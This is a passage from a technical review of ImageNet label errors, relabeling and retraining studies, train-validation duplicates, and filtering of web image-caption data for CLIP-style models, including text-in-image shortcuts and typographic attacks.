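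EVA-02's tiny net gain combines larger gains and losses. Correcting the labels gave it credit for about 1,400 images in which it had named a valid class but the original label was wrong. Its total rose by only about 24 images, so it must have lost credit for at least 1,370 others, in which it had predicted the original wrong label. That is a third of the 4,150 wrongly labeled images that show some ImageNet class. Some of these predictions may be ordinary confusions, as between the two snakes. Others probably come from similar labeling errors in the training set.

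The new boxes also allow a rough test of how much models depend on an object's surroundings. When Volkov and colleagues cropped each image to its largest box, EVA-02, a supervised network, lost 10.8 points and Gemma 4, a multimodal language model, lost 5.6. Removing the surroundings seems to hurt EVA-02 more. However, the crops also differ in size and framing from its training images, so shortcut reliance may not account for the whole loss.

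### Why annotation takes more than one pass

Volkov and colleagues argue that nobody can realistically finish annotation on this scale in one pass, because people discover errors and unclear definitions only by annotating. They had expected their earlier analysis of ImageNet's problems and trained annotators to be enough. At first they asked annotators to label every visible object, but the annotators found cars and socks so small that only the context identified them, and the labels came to depend on how hard each person looked. The researchers then limited the labels to objects that stand out at first sight. They had to make other changes partway through because of questions such as whether a toy gun is a gun.

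The annotators' own labels also needed checking. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) first relabeled 625 of the classes. In a case study, annotators then re-examined difficult images where their labels differed from the answers of the language model GPT-4o. They adopted the model's answer or added it to their own about half the time, and otherwise kept their original labels, so the model could not have replaced them.

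Kisel and colleagues found that 57.2% of the validation images had been checked in more than one earlier correction study, but that the studies agreed on the labels for only 33% of the full validation set. Estimates of the share of images with several valid labels range from 11% to 33.3%. More rounds of correction can make the labels consistent, but they can't settle questions that have no single answer, such as how small an object can be and still count. ReImageNet's labels may also reflect the annotators' backgrounds and the models' suggestions, and they don't cover the training set.

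### Wrong labels among the hardest images

Researchers often build difficult benchmarks from images that existing models get wrong, but this selects mislabeled images as well as hard ones. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 supervised classifiers on the validation set and checked their failures against ReImageNet. All 66 failed on 1,892 images, and 61% of those with a clear new annotation had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set.

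The share of wrong labels among the selected images is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels before selection, $c$ is the share of wrongly labeled images that the selection keeps, and $f$ is the share of all images that it keeps. With $\pi$ at 11.1%, $f$ at 3.8% and $\theta$ at 61%, $c$ is about 21%. The selection keeps only about 1.7% of the correctly labeled images, so a wrongly labeled image is about 12 times as likely to be kept. Each time a stricter selection halved the number of images kept, the share of wrong labels among them rose by a factor of about 1.4.

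This gives a rough upper limit for AFLite, which also keeps images that are hard to predict. If 11.1% of ImageNet's training labels are wrong too, and AFLite kept every mislabeled image, those images would make up about 28% of the 40% of images that remain. The true figure is probably lower, but even a smaller increase in the share of wrong labels could offset part of the benefit of filtering.

Label errors are more common in some published benchmarks than in others. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that a CLIP model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and 32% of those Guo could check have no correct label among the accepted answers. For ImageNet-A, one annotator found wrong labels in 10% of the 140 images that could be decided, about the same as in ImageNet itself. People had selected clear pictures for ImageNet-A after the models failed on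 them, which probably helped keep the error rate down. Label errors are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the ImageNet-A results for AFLite and other methods.

Wrong labels can also change conclusions about robustness. *Effective robustness* is a model's accuracy on an unfamiliar test set minus what its ordinary accuracy would predict. Guo found that 22 zero-shot image-text models, which are not trained on ImageNet's labels, had an average effective robustness of −3.7 points on ImageNet-Hard with the original labels and +2.1 with corrected ones.

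The change of sign is uncertain, though. Outside the ImageNet half of the benchmark, two language models judged the labels, choosing from candidate classes that came partly from an image-text model, which could favor the type of model under test. On the ImageNet half, which people had relabeled, effective robustness rose from −12.5 to −8.4 but stayed negative. Correcting the labels raised effective robustness by about four to six points, but the tested models' apparent advantage depends on the language models' less reliable corrections.

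In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 networks and found them 6 to 14 points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original validation set. When any valid label counted as correct, the gap shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and it was below one point for 78 networks. They attribute much of the initial gap to ImageNetV2's larger share of images with several objects, about 48% compared with 16% in the original set.

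But the two sets of labels came from different annotation projects, and ReImageNet has since found several valid labels in a third of the original validation images. If the ImageNetV2 annotators accepted more labels per image, that would also narrow the gap. An earlier study, cited by Anzaku and colleagues, labeled 1,000 images from each set and found much closer shares with several valid labels, 34.4% and 30.0%. The lenient scores probably overstate how much of the drop comes from the single-label rule.

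### Retraining without suspect images

Correcting the training set is harder because it has 25 times as many images as the validation set. Beyer and colleagues used a strong network, BiT-L, to find suspect labels. They divided the training images into ten parts, trained BiT-L on nine and used it to predict the labels of the remaining one, and repeated this for each part. They then deleted every image whose label differed from BiT-L's prediction, about 10% of the total, and did not relabel any training images.

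They also tried a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so a high probability for "monitor" doesn't have to lower the probability of "desk". The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy on the original validation labels, then on ReaL.

| Training | 90 epochs | 270 epochs | 900 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 76.0% / 82.5% | 76.9% / 82.9% | 75.9% / 81.6% |
| Suspect images deleted | 76.4% / 82.8% | 77.8% / 83.7% | 77.4% / 83.3% |
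| Suspect images deleted, separate question for each class | 76.6% / 83.1% | 78.2% / 84.3% | 78.5% / 84.1% |

Deletion alone raised accuracy on the original labels by 0.4 points in the shortest runs and by 1.5 in the longest, which is consistent with a network memorizing wrong labels when it trains for a long time. The choice of images probably mattered, since deleting a random 10% would presumably not have raised accuracy.

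Beyer and colleagues did not measure shortcut reliance, and their method could increase it. Like deleting the hardest images, it may remove correctly labeled images that lack the usual cue, such as waterbirds on land. It also keeps any image whose official label BiT-L predicts from a cue.

### Labels for each region

Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Re-labeling ImageNet*, corrected labels instead of deleting images. They addressed a problem with standard training, which shows the network a random crop of each picture under the label of the whole picture. They estimate that 8% of these crops do not overlap the labeled object. If a picture labeled "ox" also shows a barn, a crop of the barn alone still has the label "ox". Training on such crops teaches the network to predict the object from its surroundings.

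Their method, ReLabel, uses the network EfficientNet-L2 to score the classes in each cell of a 15 by 15 grid over the image. For each crop, it averages the scores in the corresponding region and turns them into probabilities:

$$q_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Here $s_c$ is the average score of class $c$ in the crop, and $q_c$ is its share of the new label. Suppose a crop scores 1 for "ox", 3 for "barn" and 2 for "fence", ignoring all other classes. Its label is then 9% ox, 67% barn and 24% fence, instead of 100% ox. Yun and colleagues compute the scores once, before training, so the method adds little to the training time.

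ReLabel raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.5% to 78.9% on ImageNet's original labels and from 83.6% to 85.0% on ReaL. Each of its two changes to the training labels also helped on its own. Using several labels for the whole image gave 78.5% on the original labels, and using one label per region gave 78.4%. Replacing the human labels with one machine-made label per image left accuracy at 77.5%.

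Yun and colleagues also tested shortcut reliance with a version of Xiao and colleagues' background test that chooses misleading backgrounds for each object. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 34.6%, a much larger gain than on ordinary images. They attribute the gain to the regional labels, which is plausible because these labels no longer reward the network for predicting "ox" from a barn. But they did not run the background test with the other kinds of label. Some of the gain may also come from knowledge that EfficientNet-L2 learned from its 300 million additional training images and passed on through its scores.

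Regional labels can separate an object from its surroundings but not from a cue on top of it, such as the carton watermark. EfficientNet-L2 learned the ImageNet classes from the original labels, so it may reproduce their biases.

The VOLO networks are trained with a related method, in which another network, itself trained only on ImageNet-1k, labels small patches of each image. Anzaku and colleagues suggest that this helps VOLO recognize several objects in one picture. In Neuhaus and colleagues' test with photographs of a cue alone, VOLO-D5 also scored higher than the other networks listed above trained only on ImageNet-1k. The patch labels may have contributed, but VOLO also has a different architecture and higher ordinary accuracy. A controlled test would train the same network with and without these labels.

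### Duplicates in the training and validation sets

Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 validation images had exact copies in the training set, each with a different label. ImageNet's organizers had apparently removed duplicates within each class but not between classes. Of the 331 training copies they could check, 66.2% had a label that was also valid, so many of these pictures show several objects.

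To measure the effect, Vasudevan and colleagues deleted the copies from the training set and trained the networks again.

| Network | Training copies | Accuracy on all validation images | Accuracy on the 797 duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Kept | 76.0% | 26.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Deleted | 76.0% | 40.2% |
| ViT-3B, a very large vision transformer | Kept | 89.5% | 42.5% |
| ViT-3B | Deleted | 89.4% | 45.1% |

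ResNet-50 got about 106 more of the duplicates right, presumably because it no longer learned the other label for the same picture. Those images make up only 0.2% of the validation set, and small losses on other images offset the gain, so the duplicates are a real flaw but have little effect on overall accuracy.

Near-duplicates are harder to find. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) reported 890 validation images with near-duplicates in the training set. Kisel and colleagues checked the candidates by hand and counted 269. The matching images can be crops of the same picture or photographs of the same object from slightly different angles. Most have the same label, so a network could classify the validation image correctly by remembering the scene. Leaving these images out of the test hardly changed accuracy, but there are too few of them to affect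 the average much.

### How a better network can score worse

If the validation set has the same systematic errors as the training set, a network gets credit for learning them. Its measured accuracy is

$$A = (1 - e)\,a + e\,r$$

where $e$ is the share of wrong validation labels, $a$ is the network's accuracy on correctly labeled images, and $r$ is how often it predicts the wrong label on the others.

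Suppose 12% of the validation labels are wrong. A network trained on the original labels matches 88% of the correct validation labels ($a$) and 33% of the wrong ones ($r$), so it scores 81.4%. A network trained on corrected labels has an $a$ of 90% and an $r$ of 5%. It recognizes more objects but scores only 79.8%. These numbers are invented, apart from the 12%, but EVA-02's results suggest that an $r$ of a third is realistic.

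The training images in ImageNet's "canoe" class mostly show canoes, with many kayaks among them, but Kisel and colleagues found that all 50 validation images show kayaks. OpenCLIP, which compares images with class names, recognized 48% of these validation images when the class was named "canoe" and 100% when it was named "kayak". Removing the kayaks from the training images would make the label more accurate but would probably lower a model's validation accuracy on the class.

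Even when labels are accurate, a network can score well by relying on a cue that the training and validation sets share. In the class "planetarium", 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires, which also appears many times in the training set. A network that recognized only this building would score 68% on the class. Deleting most of the building's training images to make the class more varied might help the network recognize other planetariums but still lower its validation accuracy.

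Corrected validation labels would show the improvement on canoes but not the one on planetariums, because the Buenos Aires pictures are already labeled correctly. Accepting several labels per picture also doesn't show how a network reached its answer. A network that predicts "desktop computer" from the monitor is marked correct whenever the computer is also in the picture.

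## Filtering images that contain their own caption

CLIP and similar models learn from pictures on the web, using their captions in place of labels. If the words of the caption also appear in the picture, as on a book cover, a model can match the two by reading, without recognizing any object. The web has more pictures than most researchers can afford to train on, so some have tried deleting those from which a model would mainly learn to read.

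### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. During training, CLIP gets a batch of $B$ image-caption pairs and learns to make each image's embedding more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. Shechter and Carmon (2025), in *Filter Like You Test*, define the loss for image $i$ as

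$$-\log \frac{e^{\tau s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the embeddings of image $i$ and caption $j$, so $s_{ii}$ is the image's similarity to its own caption. The learned number $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. A second term compares each caption with all the images in the same way.

Suppose $\tau$ is 20 and an image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.25 and 0.20 to two others. The loss is 0.41. If reading the caption in the image raises the first similarity to 0.40, the loss falls to 0.07. Learning to recognize the object could then reduce the loss only slightly further.

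To classify an ImageNet image, CLIP compares it with 1,000 short captions, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and picks the most similar one. This method, called zero-shot classification, requires no labeled examples of the classes.

OpenAI collected about 400 million image-caption pairs for the original CLIP by searching for captions that matched about 500,000 queries, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). It did not release them. LAION, the best-known open alternative, was filtered with OpenAI's CLIP to keep only pairs whose *CLIP score*, the similarity between image and caption, was above about 0.28.

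### How often the caption is in the picture

*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) ran text-recognition software on 1.99 billion images from LAION-2B and compared the words it found with the captions. The software found text in 54.6% of the images, and in 33% at least one word also appeared in the caption. Overall, 15% of caption words appeared in the picture, or 30% allowing for misspellings and recognition errors.

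CLIP-based filtering is one reason for these high figures. Lin and colleagues painted over the text in the images and measured the CLIP scores again. The average fell from 0.336 to 0.297, but only to 0.326 when they painted over randomly placed areas instead. A filter that uses this score therefore favors pictures that contain their own caption. In CC12M, a set of web images filtered with rules instead of CLIP, only 6% of caption words appeared in the picture.

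In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) examined 500 LAION image-caption pairs by hand. In about 40% of the pairs, text in the image matched the caption. In 20.7% of all pairs, that text was the only part of the image that matched, though with a sample of this size the figure could be off by about 3.5 points. The other half of the 40% also showed what the caption described, such as a bottle of wine with the word "vintage" on the label. They wanted to delete the pairs in which only the text matched and keep those that also showed what the caption described.

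### T-MARS

Their method, T-MARS (Text Masking and Re-Scoring), works in three steps:

1. Software finds the areas of the image that contain text. It doesn't have to read the text, which makes this step about ten times cheaper than text recognition.
2. The program fills these areas with the average color of the surrounding pixels.
3. An existing CLIP model measures the similarity between the masked image and the original caption. T-MARS drops the half of the pairs with the lowest scores, or all those below a fixed threshold.

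For example, masking might lower a book cover's score from 0.34 to 0.15 and a wine bottle's from 0.33 to 0.29. With a threshold of 0.28, T-MARS would drop the book and keep the bottle. The new model then trains on the unmasked images of the remaining pairs.

The main alternative, text matching, drops a pair if text in the image shares at least five consecutive characters with the caption. It keeps images with unrelated text. The table shows how each method handled the 500 pairs.

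| What matches the caption | Share of pairs | Kept by text matching | Kept by T-MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture, which has no text | 46.7% | 99% | 67% |
| The picture, which also has unrelated text | 9.8% | 89% | 71% |
| Both the picture and its text | 19.1% | 22% | 48% |
| Only the text | 20.7% | 8% | 7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% | 100% | 29% |

Both methods removed nearly all the pairs that matched only through text. T-MARS kept more of the pairs where the picture matched too, but still dropped half. It also dropped most of the mismatched pairs, which text matching cannot detect. Some of its advantage may therefore come from removing bad captions rather than from its treatment of text.

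Maini and colleagues tested the filters on *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark that fixes the pool of web data, the training code and the 38 test sets, so only the choice of training pairs varies. At its medium scale, the pool has 128 million pairs and every model trains on 128 million samples, counting repeats.

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | ImageNet variants | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
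| None | 128 million | 17.6% | 15.2% | 25.8% |
| LAION's rules | 13 million | 23.0% | 19.8% | 29.2% |
| Highest 30% by CLIP score | 38 million | 27.3% | 23.0% | 32.8% |
| Text matching | 34 million | 29.4% | 24.7% | 34.3% |
| T-MARS | 25 million | 33.0% | 27.0% | 36.1% |

T-MARS almost doubled ImageNet accuracy while deleting four fifths of the image-caption pairs. It also raised accuracy on unfamiliar images, though the models were still weak. T-MARS combined with a second filter reached 33.8% accuracy, which gives the 6.5-point lead over CLIP-score filtering advertised in the paper. T-MARS alone led by 5.7 points.

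An experiment on 64 million LAION pairs isolates the effect of masking better, because both filters kept exactly half of the data. A ResNet-50 reached 25.7% on ImageNet when trained on the pairs with the highest CLIP scores before masking, and 32.5% when trained on those with the highest scores after masking. Training on all the pairs gave 26.3%, so filtering by the ordinary CLIP score was slightly worse than not filtering. Filtering by text matching gave 29.1%, but it kept 86% of these pairs, compared with about 65% of the 500 that people had checked. The reason is unclear, but the software may have missed much of the text.

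Maini and colleagues also tested each kind of pair separately by adding artificial examples to a small training set. Images that showed the right object were about equally useful with matching text, unrelated text or no text. Images that matched their caption only through text did as much harm as mismatched ones. However, these images had the caption printed over a picture of something else, so they may be more misleading than a real book cover.

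### Why deletion raises accuracy here

On ImageNet-A, AFLite's filtered set never beat the full ImageNet training set, whereas T-MARS easily beat the full pool. The main difference is how much useful training the deleted images would have displaced. In DataComp's medium test, a model trained without filtering sees each of the 128 million pairs once, while a model trained with T-MARS sees each of the remaining 25 million about five times. Deleting a book cover lets the model train again on a useful picture that it has seen only a few times.

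This advantage shrinks as training gets longer. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), by the researchers who developed T-MARS, models how an image loses its usefulness with repetition:

$$b_{k+1} = b \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/h}$$

Here $b$ describes how fast new data lower the model's error, $b_{k+1}$ is the corresponding value for data the model has already seen $k$ times, and $h$ is the number of repetitions it takes to halve that value. If $h$ were 8, the value would fall to a sixteenth of $b$ after 32 repetitions.

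Filtering by LAION's rules beat no filtering by an average of 7.5 points across 18 tasks when models trained on 128 million samples. Beyond about 450 million samples, the unfiltered pool was better. By that point, a model trained only on the tenth of the pool that passed the filter had seen each image-caption pair more than 30 times. T-MARS showed a similar trend, with milder filtering working better in longer training.

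ImageNet-1k is already far along this curve. A ResNet-50 trained for 90 epochs processes 115 million images, close to DataComp's 128 million, but they are the same 1.28 million images repeated 90 times. Deleting half of them while keeping the total the same would mean repeating each remaining image 180 times, and the extra repetitions would probably add little. The formula describes CLIP-style training, so it may not fit ordinary classifiers exactly.

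Deleting images from a fixed dataset can still help if their labels are wrong, as when Beyer and colleagues removed images with suspect labels. Most shortcut images, however, are labeled correctly. A watermarked photo of a carton still shows a carton, so it resembles the wine bottle photo that T-MARS is supposed to keep.

### Training with and without text

Lin and colleagues tested a stricter filter that removes every image with detectable text. They trained CLIP models on equally large subsets of LAION-2B, including a random subset as a control for dataset size. The table gives results for the ResNet-50 version.

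| Training images | ImageNet, 3 million pairs | ImageNet, 12 million pairs | Average of 38 tests, 12 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.4% | 36.0% | 35.4% |
| No text | 22.8% | 40.9% | 37.2% |
| All with text | 7.1% | 12.9% | 21.8% |
| Text, but no word from the caption | 19.3% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Text with at least 30% of the caption's words | 3.1% | 5.5% | 15.9% |
| Text with all of the caption's words | 1.2% | 1.7% | 11.2% |

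Removing all text raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.9 points with 12 million pairs. But the fourth row shows that text itself did little harm. Images whose text shared no words with the caption were almost as useful as random ones, while the model learned hardly anything about objects from images that contained the whole caption. This supports Maini and colleagues' decision not to delete every image with text, although neither paper compares the two filters directly.

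Lin and colleagues also grouped images by how much their CLIP score fell when the text was painted over. The images whose scores fell most had the highest original scores, 0.376 on average, but a model trained on 3 million of them reached only 0.9% accuracy on ImageNet. A model trained on images whose scores rose without the text reached 18.1%, although those images had an average original score of only 0.319.

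A larger test used only LAION-2B images that had no text and scored high on CLIP and aesthetic measures. After duplicates were deleted, 107 million pairs remained. A CLIP model trained on them reached 52.6% on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's CLIP and 66.6% for one trained on LAION-2B. It was trained on far fewer pairs than either, and there was no comparison model trained on a random 107 million pairs, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from removing text.

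### Do the models rely less on text?

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that a model has stopped relying on text in images. Lin and colleagues tested this by giving models images of single words on a blank background. The similarity between the image of a word and the word itself was 0.163 for the model trained on images without text, 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for the LAION-2B model. Similarities from different models are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

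*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested 99 CLIP-type models on photographs of 1,162 scenes, each with an object next to a handwritten note that named something else. A clock, for example, might have a note that read "taxi". The models had to choose between the two names. Their accuracy was 26 points lower on average than when the researchers covered the words. One of OpenAI's larger CLIP models fell from 99.1% to 40.1%.

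They also compared ViT-B/16 models trained on different data. The model trained on DataComp's unfiltered large pool got 88.7% of the scenes with notes right. Accuracy was 71.2% for the model trained on pairs from the same pool with high CLIP scores, and 69.2% for the one trained on LAION-2B. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that CLIP-based filtering favors images that contain text.

A model can also score high on this test because it is bad at reading text. A model trained on DataComp's own selection scored 80.1% when the selection came from the large pool but 68.4% when it came from the largest pool, probably because more training also improves reading. None of the models in this comparison used T-MARS, so its effect on the shortcut remains untested.

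### When reading is a wanted skill

Some tasks, such as answering questions about receipts or road signs, require a model to read text in images. Lin and colleagues measured how filtering affects this ability using BLIP, a model that can also write captions and answer questions. They trained it on 3 million pairs of each kind and then fine-tuned it for each task.

| Task | Random pairs | No text | All with text |
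|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about ordinary photographs | 71.1% | 71.2% | 68.9% |
| Questions that require reading | 15.4% | 13.7% | 19.1% |
| Finding a photograph from its caption | 48.9% | 50.0% | 42.9% |
| Finding an image from a caption that refers to its text | 56.3% | 31.8% | 70.1% |

Removing text barely improved the tasks that require only seeing and almost halved accuracy on the last one.

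Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, used the opposite filter, keeping images that contain text. They trained image networks on web pictures without captions, then connected them to a language model. On questions about charts and text, the score was 26.8 with all the pictures, 33.2 with only the half that contained text, and 40.4 with only the 1.3% that showed charts, tables or documents. The average over all question types also rose, from 50.8 to 53.7, but the score on general questions fell from 72.8 to 70.7 with the strictest filter. Because these networks trained without captions, they could not learn the shortcut of using text in a picture to match it with its caption.

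Developers of commercial models also deliberately collect images that contain text. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes gathering documents, infographics and tables to improve the model's reading. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes sorting training pictures by the presence and language of text, so that an image generator learns to produce legible text.

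### Filters of 2025 and 2026

T-MARS no longer has the best results on DataComp. At the medium scale, Shechter and Carmon reached 40.1% on ImageNet, 7 points more than T-MARS, and 37.5% on average over the 38 tests, only 1.4 points more. Their method learns to combine 12 existing scores for each image-caption pair. To do this, it weights the pairs, updates a CLIP model with them, and checks whether the update helped on ImageNet's training images. None of the 12 scores involves masking text. The method may still remove many book covers, because they don't help with ImageNet, but it also favors pictures that resemble ImageNet's. This probably explains why the ImageNet gain was so much larger than the average gain.

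*Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) found a similar effect. Its filter beat an older one on 19 of DataComp's test sets but did worse on those related to ImageNet, because the developers of the older filter had tuned it on ImageNet. Exact comparisons with older results are getting harder as web images disappear. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) reports downloading only 11.49 million of the 12.8 million pairs in DataComp's small pool.

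Some new methods still begin with CLIP similarity, the score that favors printed captions. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) keeps the 70% of pairs that score highest, then checks how much the match depends on individual phrases. *TuringViT* (2026) filters images from LAION-2B and DataComp-1B for quality and replaces their web captions with generated ones. This relabeling could weaken the shortcut if the new captions describe what is in the picture instead of repeating its text.

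Models can also become accurate without any filter for text in images. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started with 2.3 billion image-caption pairs chosen by their captions alone. Its largest model averaged 86.6% on ImageNet and five variants of it, while the best model in *DataComp* had reached 79.2% on ImageNet alone in 2023. A version of the largest *Perception Encoder* model, connected to a language model, scored 94.6 on DocVQA, which tests question answering about documents. Good recognition and good reading therefore seem compatible, but neither score measures whether a misleading note in an image would fool the model.

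Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* that such notes still fool CLIP. They find the parts of the network responsible and adjust them without retraining, which changes the model rather than the data. Larger systems can read a note without being misled by it. In Westerhoff and colleagues' test, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, a language model connected to OpenAI's CLIP, got 58.0% of the scenes with notes right. The 34-billion-parameter version, with the same image network, got 84.9%, and GPT-4o got 96.8%.
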